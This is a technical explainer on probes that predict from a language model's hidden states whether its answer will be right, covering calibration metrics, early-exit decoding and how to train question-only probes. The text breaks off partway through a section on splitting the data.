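# Predicting whether a language model will be right from its intermediate layers, and why the predictors do not carry over between models

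## What these classifiers read and what they predict

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model and returns a probability that the model's answer is right. It can do this before the model finishes the answer, and in some set-ups before the model starts it. Engineers can use the probability to save computation, to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, or to send doubtful ones to a person. Probes often do well on the model that supplied their training examples, but on another model they tend to give wrong probabilities, or scores unrelated to whether the answer is right.

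*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the technique to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning. Researchers later tried to predict correctness in the same way.

### From a token to a hidden state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist mainly of a stack of similar layers.

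The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token in the text. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters, d is 896. The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer changes it in two steps. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect whether the sentence concerns rivers or money. A small network called an MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps compute a change and add it to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

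h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The result, h_ℓ, is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ. It equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Researchers also call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each of those tokens a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Confidence taken from these probabilities is called output confidence.

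Applying the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer also shows which token the model would choose if it stopped there. This technique is called the "logit lens". Early layers typically give diffuse predictions, and later layers narrow them down. Barez and colleagues warn that an intermediate hidden state may have a different format from the final layer's, so the reading can be inaccurate even when the information is present. The hidden state may also contain information that the next-token probabilities do not show at all. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered sentence structure, facts about the world, and even the right answer when the model wrote a wrong one.

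### The probe itself

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of d weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the total z to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the probe consists of 897 numbers: 896 weights and b.

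To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token for each one, and labels it, for example 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model is "frozen", meaning its own weights don't change, so training the probe cannot make the model better or worse. The probe's only connection to the model is h. Belinkov stresses that a probe's score depends jointly on the probe, its training data, the model and the model's training data.

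Some probes are more elaborate. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allowed an extra nonlinear layer, but the search over settings often selected a probe without one. Simple probes need less computation. They also reduce a risk described by Barez and colleagues, that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

### Two things called "early exit"

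The phrase "early exit" has two meanings in this literature, and papers on one kind rarely stop to mention the other.

Exit by layer reduces the computation per token, though the text can be as long as before. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), the model computes a confidence score after each layer. Once the score passes a threshold, the model takes the next token from that layer and skips the remaining layers. Exit by length leaves the computation per token unchanged and reduces the number of tokens in the response. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and Zhang and colleagues cut the chain off when a probe predicted that an intermediate answer was likely to be right.

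The term "overthinking" also has two meanings in this literature. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP*, use it for running an easy input through layers it does not need, while Zhang and colleagues use it for writing further reasoning after the right answer has appeared.

### Three different targets

The probe's formula doesn't specify what the label stands for. Three choices are common, and a probe that predicts one of them well may be of little use for predicting the others. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.2, and that "Sydney" was already its top choice two thirds of the way through its layers.

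An exit classifier predicts whether an intermediate layer's top token matches the final layer's. In the example the two match, so the label is 1, even though stopping early would give the same wrong answer as the full model. These labels require no answer key because they come from the final layer's output. Schuster and colleagues trained their exit classifier this way, with every other parameter frozen.

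Next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and the text continues with it, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the text continues with "a planned city" instead, the loss on "a" may be just as high, although that sentence is also true. So the loss measures how much the text departed from the model's prediction, and a wrong fact is only one possible cause. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trains probes on a version of this loss with the part explained by output confidence removed. He calls the result "decision quality" and adds that it is "not a claim about reasoning correctness or semantic truth".

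A correctness probe predicts whether the answer as a whole is right, and in the example the label is 0. Someone or something has to supply that verdict: an answer key, a set of software tests, or another model acting as judge. The probe can read the hidden state at various moments:

- Before the answer begins. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.
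- Partway through. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where those tokens do not yet state an answer.
- At each intermediate answer in a long chain of reasoning, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues.
- At the end of an answer that the model did not write. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, fed their models right and wrong answers from a dataset and trained probes to tell them apart.

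The last of these is a somewhat different task, because it involves recognising that a given statement is false rather than predicting that the model's own answer will be wrong. Cho and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to answers that the model writes freely.

### Ranking and calibration

Three measures are commonly used to evaluate probes. All three can be calculated from just the probe's score for each answer and whether the answer was right.

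AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, and is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, asks whether the scores mean what they appear to mean as probabilities. One sorts the answers into groups by score, commonly ten groups of equal width, and takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

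ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − average score_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and n is the number in all.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the classifier's score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better.

Now take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and two probes.

| | Score for each right answer | Score for each wrong answer | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
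|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Probe B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the answers are right. Probe A scores every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8, so its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.1 for the right answers and 0.8 for the wrong ones, which gives an ECE of 0.45 if each score has its own group. If both scores fall in one group, the average score is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.35. The Brier score averages 0.01 for the right answers and 0.64 for the wrong ones. Probe B scores every answer 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

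*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this degenerate case as a reason to report ECE and AUROC together. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) favours the Brier score over ECE because it reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. Despite this advantage, probe B also gets the better Brier score here, because A's confidence in wrong answers adds more error than B's vagueness.

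Probe A is still the one to keep, because replacing its scores of 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0 reduces both ECE and the Brier score to zero. Recalibration means learning such a replacement from labelled answers. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing map of the scores never changes AUROC. Such a map also cannot help probe B, because its equal scores stay equal.

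Real probes can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, and tested them on types of problem they had not seen. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to AIME problems, which come from a mathematics competition, as well as a probe trained on AIME itself (AUROC 0.81 against 0.80), but its ECE was 0.31, against 0.10 for the AIME probe. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a tolerable ECE of 0.10 on the logic puzzles, but its AUROC was 0.56, close to guessing. Reporting only one of the two measures would have hidden one of these failures.

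### Uses, and who can use them

Which measure matters depends on how the predictions are used. A reviewer with time to check one answer in five needs a good ranking of the answers, but not accurate probabilities. A rule such as "stop reasoning once the answer is 90% likely to be right" also needs calibration, as does a system that abstains whenever the risk of error exceeds a stated limit. A team could instead set the threshold by trial and error on labelled answers, but would have to recheck it whenever the model or the questions changed.

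All these uses require access to the hidden states, which is available to anyone who runs a model with published weights and to companies running their own models. Customers who receive only the model's output have to ask the model how sure it is, or use output confidence if the provider discloses token probabilities. On trivia and other knowledge questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did.

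### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A high AUROC shows that a classifier can predict correctness from h, but not that the model's later layers use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with correctness. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe that read the last token of a programming task predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's code would pass its tests, but the length of the task description alone gave 0.657.

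To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state. One method removes the probe's direction from the hidden state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this for grammatical properties and found, as Belinkov reports, that removing a property can make little difference even when the property is easy to read. Another method, steering, adds a multiple of w to the hidden state while the model writes. If the model relies on that direction, steering towards "correct" should produce more correct answers.

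Experiments on steering models toward correct answers have given conflicting results. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model of 3 million parameters on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target and backtracking from dead ends. By the end of the model's working, a probe could predict success with an AUROC of about 0.94, but steering hardly helped. In one test on 256 puzzles, pushing along the probes' directions in all 22 attention heads (the parallel units within attention) corrected 3 wrong answers but made 7 right ones wrong. Even steering along a direction optimised to make correct final answers more likely gave no consistent gain.

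Cho and colleagues tested steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Steering Qwen2-7B away from "correct" raised its error rate from 0.56 to 0.61, and steering towards it lowered the rate to 0.52. Steering in random directions barely changed the error rate, and five other models showed the same pattern. The improvement is modest, since the model still got more than half the questions wrong, but it is hard to attribute to random disturbance.

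The difference may lie in the tasks. A constant shift in the hidden states could move a model from a common misconception to a correct fact it has also stored, but a number puzzle requires specific steps in order, which a constant shift can't supply. Neither paper tests this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that their probe cut the number of tokens by 24% without loss of accuracy, and they conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't use that information. Nwadike and colleagues object that this work never intervened on the hidden states. The saving shows that the models kept writing when they could have stopped, but not whether the same information shapes their reasoning in other ways.

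A probe used for flagging or stopping only needs to be able to read the signal. But if that signal is a by-product of the model's work, or a correlate such as the length of the task, its link to correctness can change with the model or the questions, even if the answers are as good as before.

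## Stopping at an intermediate layer

Exit by layer means checking a confidence score after each layer, for every token the model writes, and skipping the remaining layers once the score reaches a threshold. If the score never reaches the threshold, the token goes through the whole model.

To get a token from an intermediate layer, the system needs a readout, which converts that layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest readout is the logit lens, which reuses the model's own output matrix, but it works badly for most layers. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, at the last token of 5,000 prompts. The layer's top token matched the final layer's for none of the prompts at layer 18, 32% at layer 32 and 78% at layer 35. If a match persists once it appears, the figures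 for all layers imply that even a system that always stops at the first match would skip about three of the 36 layers on average.

A trained readout predicts the next token much better from the same states. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) fits a matrix that translates an intermediate hidden state into the format the output matrix expects. It counts an early token as acceptable if it is among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. At layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, the plain logit lens gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while the fitted matrix gave one 61 to 78% of the time, depending on the kind of text. Developers can also train the model itself to predict the next token from several layers. According to *FlexEE* (2026), this makes the intermediate layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 much better at prediction and leaves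 the final layer almost unchanged.

### Confident Adaptive Language Modeling

Schuster and colleagues trained the model itself. They used T5, an older Google model in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output. Only the writing stack, which has eight layers, exits early. In training they added up the next-token losses of all eight layers, with weights that rise from 1/36 for the first layer to 8/36 for the last. They then compared three confidence scores:

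- Softmax response is the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities at that layer.
- Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the hidden states after this layer and after the one before. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The idea is that a state that has stopped changing has probably settled on a token.
- The exit classifier is a linear probe on the hidden state.

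The exit classifier was trained on seven examples per token, one for each layer below the final layer. Each example was labeled by whether that layer's prediction matched the final layer's. The classifier uses the same weights at every layer, so it adds only d + 1 parameters to the model.

A mistake near the start of a text does more damage than one near the end, because every later token builds on it. Schuster and colleagues therefore let the threshold fall as the text grows:

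λ_t = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N)

Here t is the number of tokens so far, N is the maximum length and τ sets how quickly the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold drops from 0.82 to about 0.72. λ was chosen with a statistical test that limits how much the output may differ, on average, from the full model's.

The next table gives the average number of layers used per token and the estimated speed-up, with the average difference from the full model's output limited to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

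| Confidence score | News summaries | English–French translation | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 5.73 layers, 1.41× | 3.35 layers, 2.01× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
| Hidden-state saturation | 8.00 layers, 1.00× | 7.68 layers, 1.00× | 2.00 layers, 1.68× |
| Exit classifier | 7.16 layers, 1.42× | 5.50 layers, 2.05× | 2.59 layers, 1.10× |

With looser limits, the speed-up reached 3.5×. Softmax response needed the fewest layers, but each check multiplies the hidden state by the whole output matrix. On summaries, these checks more than doubled the total arithmetic. The system still ran faster because the hardware can start on the next layer during the check. The exit classifier used more layers but was about as fast as softmax response on the two tasks with longer outputs.

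Kaplan found the same ranking in a much newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The readout's output confidence predicted whether an early token was acceptable with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for a linear classifier on the hidden state. The similarity between neighbouring layers was almost unrelated to acceptability. On the small model, each check of output confidence takes as much computation as 38% of the layers. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure is 8.5%, because the layers are larger but the vocabulary is not.

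### Agreement with the full model

All of these tests treat the full model's choice as the standard, so a perfect exit classifier would reproduce all of the full model's errors. Disagreement with the full model can also be harmless. Schuster and colleagues give the example of "the concert was long and wonderful" where the full model would have written "wonderful and long". The first different adjective counts as a mismatch, though the meaning is the same.

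The more serious problem is that a system can agree with the full model on most tokens and still get the final answer wrong. Kaplan gave three models sixty arithmetic word problems, such as finding the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. Each model solved all sixty when run in full. Kaplan then had the models output a token from halfway through the layers whenever confidence in that token passed a threshold.

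| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

Among the seven kinds of text Kaplan tested, arithmetic had the highest share of acceptable early tokens, at about 87% for the two Qwen models. A typical solution has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five give the answer. The rest dominate the average, and they are formulaic and easy to predict. In the mileage problem, the early-exit system produced a plausible introduction followed by the figure "1000", which is not in the question. Similar errors in an essay, such as a wrong date, would be just as damaging and much harder to count.

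### Overconfident layers and their thresholds

A threshold filters out bad exits only if wrong tokens get low scores, and in early layers they often don't. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, measured this in BERT-large, a 24-layer text classifier, on a task with two possible answers. After layer 4, the model gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 for about 12% of the inputs. With a threshold of 0.7, all of these inputs would exit there with the wrong label.

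Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, saw the same pattern in text generation. They suggest that it comes from training, because the usual training loss scores only the final layer's prediction and nothing corrects an early layer that is confidently wrong. That is a hypothesis, and they don't test it separately. Their remedy divides the token scores at layer ℓ of L by a temperature before the softmax:

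T_ℓ = 1 + α(1 − ℓ/L)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With α set to 0.2, the temperature falls from nearly 1.2 at the first layer to 1 at the last, which has much the same effect as a stricter threshold for early layers. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) forbids exits before layer 16 of 32 altogether, because no confidence threshold preserved performance when earlier exits were possible.

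The right threshold also depends on the text. Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of early tokens were acceptable on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was 0.30 for arithmetic, 0.89 for explanations of everyday topics in English and 0.98 for the same topics in Chinese. A system that handles all three must use 0.98, which lowers its exit rate on arithmetic from 96% to 50%. But using 0.30 for arithmetic is risky, because the same model lost many answers even at the much stricter 0.7.

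Bajpai and Hanawal instead adjust the threshold during use. Their system tries ten values between 0.5 and 1 and gradually favours those that give the highest reward, which combines confidence, an estimate of how far to trust that confidence, and a penalty for each layer used. It needs no labels once it is running, but the reward is only as reliable as the trust estimate, which comes from labelled training data. They tested it on captioning heavily noised images with a model trained on clean ones. The full model's caption score fell to 36.4, while their system scored 35.0 and the method of Schuster and colleagues scored 31.5.

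### The states that later tokens need

Exiting early causes a problem in text generation that it doesn't cause in classification, because later tokens need vectors computed at the skipped layers. At every layer, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, from each token's hidden state. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each value to use. The model caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. If the fifth token exits after layer 12 of 24, the cache has no keys or values for it at layers 13 to 24. If the sixth token then continues past layer 12, attention in those layers can't use any information from the fifth.

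Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, describe four existing remedies, each with a cost:

- Recomputing: save the token's last hidden state and run the missing layers when a later token needs them. This gives back much of the saving.
- Ordering: never let a token go deeper than the one before it. Later tokens then have all the states they need, but a hard token late in the text cannot use the full model.
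- Copying: treat the exit layer's hidden state as the input to every skipped layer, and compute the keys and values from that. The results are approximate.
- Masking: hide the token from the layers it skipped. Quality suffers, so tokens have to exit later.

Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's hidden state to the skipped layers, and tested this by exiting at the earliest layer whose prediction matched the final layer's. The system used 1.53 of T5's eight layers on average, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. When they copied the exit layer's keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02. Each layer computes keys and values with its own matrices, so those from one layer are of little use to another.

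Shen and Zou propose a fifth way. A token that exits continues through copies of the remaining layers with weights rounded to 4 bits, which run about 2.4 times as fast and fill the cache. On four models of up to 8 billion parameters, this made text generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from the rounding. Llama 3.1 8B solved 78.2% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems at 25 tokens per second in full precision, 74.4% at 45 tokens per second with this method, and 69.8% at 47.5 tokens per second when every layer used rounded weights. With a better rounding method, the two fast versions differed in accuracy by about one percentage point. Their exit score is the similarity between neighbouring layers, which predicted almost nothing in Kaplan's test. Here it is used to predict how closely the rounded layers will follow the originals, which is easier.

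Another way to avoid the problem is to treat early exits as drafts. Wen and Feng's system drafts up to eight tokens from early layers, then runs them through the remaining layers together and keeps those the full model would also have chosen. The output is identical to the full model's, and the cache is complete. Generation was about twice as fast on the older Vicuna and CodeLlama models. Every token still passes through every layer, so the speedup comes from processing several tokens at once.

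### What happens without a fallback

If most early tokens are acceptable, one option is to drop the confidence check and take every token from the same intermediate layer. No token then uses the upper layers, so there are no missing states to fill in. Kaplan tried this in September 2026 with layer 12 of a 24-layer model, and the text typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens before it degenerated. The full model's perplexity was 1.70 on its own text and 178 on the text from layer 12. Perplexity is e raised to the average next-token loss, so a perplexity of 178 means the full model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 178 equally likely tokens.

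Kaplan attributes this mainly to compounding errors. If 70% of early tokens are acceptable and errors are independent, the chance of eight acceptable tokens in a row is about 6%. In practice, each bad token also makes the next one harder to get right, because Kaplan fitted the readout on good text. To test this, Kaplan refitted it on 2,494 tokens from the degenerate output, labelled with the full model's choices. Perplexity fell from 178 to 16, but the text still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens, so the mismatch in training data explains only part of the failure. Kaplan also mentions later measurements of a system that does reconstruct the skipped states. When every token exited early, errors in those states accumulated over long responses.

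Running the full model when confidence was low helped more than running it at regular intervals. At half the usual computation, the confidence check gave a perplexity of 3.2, compared with 14.4 for a fixed schedule. However, falling back to the full model limits the savings. On a laptop, Qwen2.5-7B ran 1.12 to 1.35 times as fast when 26 to 60% of tokens exited halfway through the model.

### Why calibrating the exits may not help

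In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues show that calibrating overconfident layers does not necessarily improve the exits, even if overconfidence causes bad ones.

Suppose a task has two equally common answers, and an exit assigns each answer its base rate of 0.5 on every input. Like probe B above, this exit is perfectly calibrated. But a threshold of 0.4 stops every input there and a threshold of 0.6 stops none, so no threshold can separate easy inputs from hard ones. If every exit instead gave the true probabilities for each input, all exits would give the same output, and there would be no reason to run any but the first. An early-exit network is useful only if its later exits can make distinctions that the earlier ones miss, and calibrating each exit separately does not ensure this.

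Stopping on calibrated confidence also wastes computation on inputs that no exit gets right. A well-calibrated network has low confidence on them at every exit, so they never pass the threshold and run through the whole network. Kubaty and colleagues therefore change the prediction target from whether the current answer is right to whether the network should stop. The label at an exit is 1 if its answer is right, or if neither it nor any later exit gets the answer right. It is 0 only when the current answer is wrong and a later exit would correct it.

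They train a small network for each exit to predict this label, using held-out examples with known answers. Its inputs are the probabilities of the five most likely classes at the current exit and the earlier exits' ratings of the same classes. The table shows results for MSDNet, an image classifier with built-in exits, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

| Exit score | Accuracy at 25% of full computation | Accuracy at 75% | ECE |
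|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 71.4% | 75.5% | 0.21 |
| Calibrated confidence | 71.9% | 75.5% | 0.02 |
| Predicted stopping label | 73.3% | 75.6% | 0.15 |

Calibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) to a tenth of its original value and improved performance by half a percentage point on the tight computation budget. The new score improved performance by almost two points, despite much worse calibration. With more computation available, the choice between the two methods made little difference. In another test, a network that researchers had deliberately made overconfident performed better than its calibrated version.

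All of these experiments used image classifiers. In generated text, a wrong exit also harms later tokens, which the stopping label doesn't account for. The label also treats a correction at the next exit the same as one at the last exit. A score trained on this label can't also be used to warn of errors, because it is high both when the answer is right and when it is wrong but no later exit would correct it.

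### Smaller gains in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked whether recent models still leave room for exits. Their early-exit adaptability score (EAS) combines two quantities for each layer ℓ of L. One is the share of layers an exit there would skip, w_ℓ = (L − ℓ)/L. The other, S_ℓ, is the cosine similarity between this layer's token scores under the logit lens and the final layer's, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

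A_ℓ = S_ℓ^α × w_ℓ^(1−α)

where α sets the balance between the two, and the EAS is the average of A_ℓ over all layers but the last. A model scores well if its layers resemble the final one early on.

They also measured an upper limit on how much computation stopping early could save. For each token, they ran the full model, then looked back for the first layer whose scores were similar enough to the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. They used 100 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

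| Model | Year | EAS | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The score fell over successive generations of Llama, which fits Wei and colleagues' reading of their results as a decline over model generations. But it rose from Qwen2 to Qwen3, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored highest of the 19 models they tested. The score predicts only roughly how many layers a model will skip. Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 7B score almost the same, but one skips 47 times as many layers as the other on MMLU. One reason may be that the scale is narrow. With α = 0.5 and the simplest rescaling,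 a 32-layer model would score about 0.47 if its intermediate outputs were all unrelated to the final one, and 0.67 if they all matched it.

The comparison of architectures is tentative too. A dense model uses all of each layer's weights for every token, a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks for each token, and a state-space model replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Wei and colleagues found dense models the most suitable for early exit and state-space models the least, but they tested only one model of each kind, and GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture of experts. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) offers some support from small models trained for the purpose. When exits saved 10% of the computation, perplexity was 55.4 for the dense model and 75.7 for the mixture of experts. However, a mixture of experts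 that ran the same layers several times in a loop reached 51.0, so using a mixture of experts doesn't rule out good early exits.

Training also seems to matter. The middle layers of Pythia-12B, an open model with published checkpoints, grew less similar to the last layer during training. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also settled on its output at a later layer than the base version did. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families mostly scored higher than smaller ones, and Wei and colleagues see the most promise in dense models above 20 billion parameters.

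The ceilings in the table apply when the logit lens is used on models as their developers released them. Schuster and colleagues could skip most of T5's layers because they had trained every layer to predict the next token. Similar training for early exit raised the score of a newer model, Llama 3 8B, from 0.46 to 0.54.

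## Building a correctness probe that reads only the question

Exiting at an intermediate layer reduces the computation for each token. A probe that predicts from the question alone whether the model will be right can save the computation for the whole answer, because the system can send a question the model will probably get wrong to a larger model, a search engine or a person before the first token is generated. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the question anyway.

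### An early version that retrained the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They added one new output to the model and read it at the question's last token. They trained the whole model along with this output, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged. Their results therefore show what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than its hidden states contained before this training.

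The table shows the largest model's results after training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
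| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities were poor. On story completion it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

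P(IK) also depends on what else is in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

Kadavath and colleagues also compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. On questions that only model A got right, P(IK) averaged 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it averaged 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. So part of the score is specific to the model, but the gaps are only 0.05 to 0.07, and much of the rest of the score may reflect how hard a question is for any model.

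### Collecting and grading answers

To build a probe for an unmodified model, a researcher first has the model answer a few thousand questions. The simplest choice is one answer per question at temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable token. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this. Kadavath and colleagues instead drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1, picking each token at random according to its probability. If 20 of the 30 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled 1 and 10 copies labelled 0 into the training set. The loss on that question is then

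−(20 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p))

which is lowest at p = 2/3, the model's success rate.

Sampling thirty answers per question takes thirty times as much compute as sampling one, but it distinguishes questions the model nearly always gets right from those it got right by luck. If the finished system will answer at temperature 0, a single answer at that temperature is enough, because its correctness is exactly what the probe needs to predict. A success rate can also overstate what the model knows. For example, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked numbers at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

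Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, first trains a probe on the hidden state after the model has answered, when more information is available. The question-only probe then learns to predict that probe's score instead of a 0 or 1 label. Across five open models, this method recovered much of the improvement in calibration that comes from waiting for the answer, and it needs no extra sampling.

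Grading by string comparison takes little compute, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare each trivia answer with all the accepted variants. A model that knows the answer can also be marked wrong for formatting it incorrectly, so most of these studies put a few solved examples in the prompt.

The choice of questions matters too. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice because a model can pick the right option by chance, which a probe cannot predict. They also looked for questions of moderate difficulty, since a model that is almost always right gives the probe few errors to learn from. Kale selected examples so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the data. This helps with training but changes the base rate, so the probe's probabilities may not fit the original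 mix of questions.

### Where to read the hidden state

Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so only the last token of the prompt has a hidden state that can reflect the whole question. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) tested this by training probes at every token of the question. Probes in the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing. Performance then improved gradually and jumped at the final tokens. Many prompts end in the same fixed text, such as "Answer:", so the last token is identical for every question and only its hidden state differs.

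The researcher saves this token's hidden state at every layer, or at regular intervals. Saving every layer of Qwen 2.5 7B gives 28 vectors of 3,584 numbers each. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues saved every second layer of their smaller models and every fourth of their larger ones. Running six models on all the questions took them about 160 hours of GPU time. Fitting a probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, so there is little reason to limit the number of probes.

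### Splitting the data and fitting the probes

The next step is to divide the questions into a training set, a validation set for choosing the layer, and a test set. All copies of a question must go in the same set. If a researcher has 30 labelled copies of each question and shuffles them before splitting, nearly every test question will also be in the training set, and a probe can score well by memorising which questions the model tends to get right.

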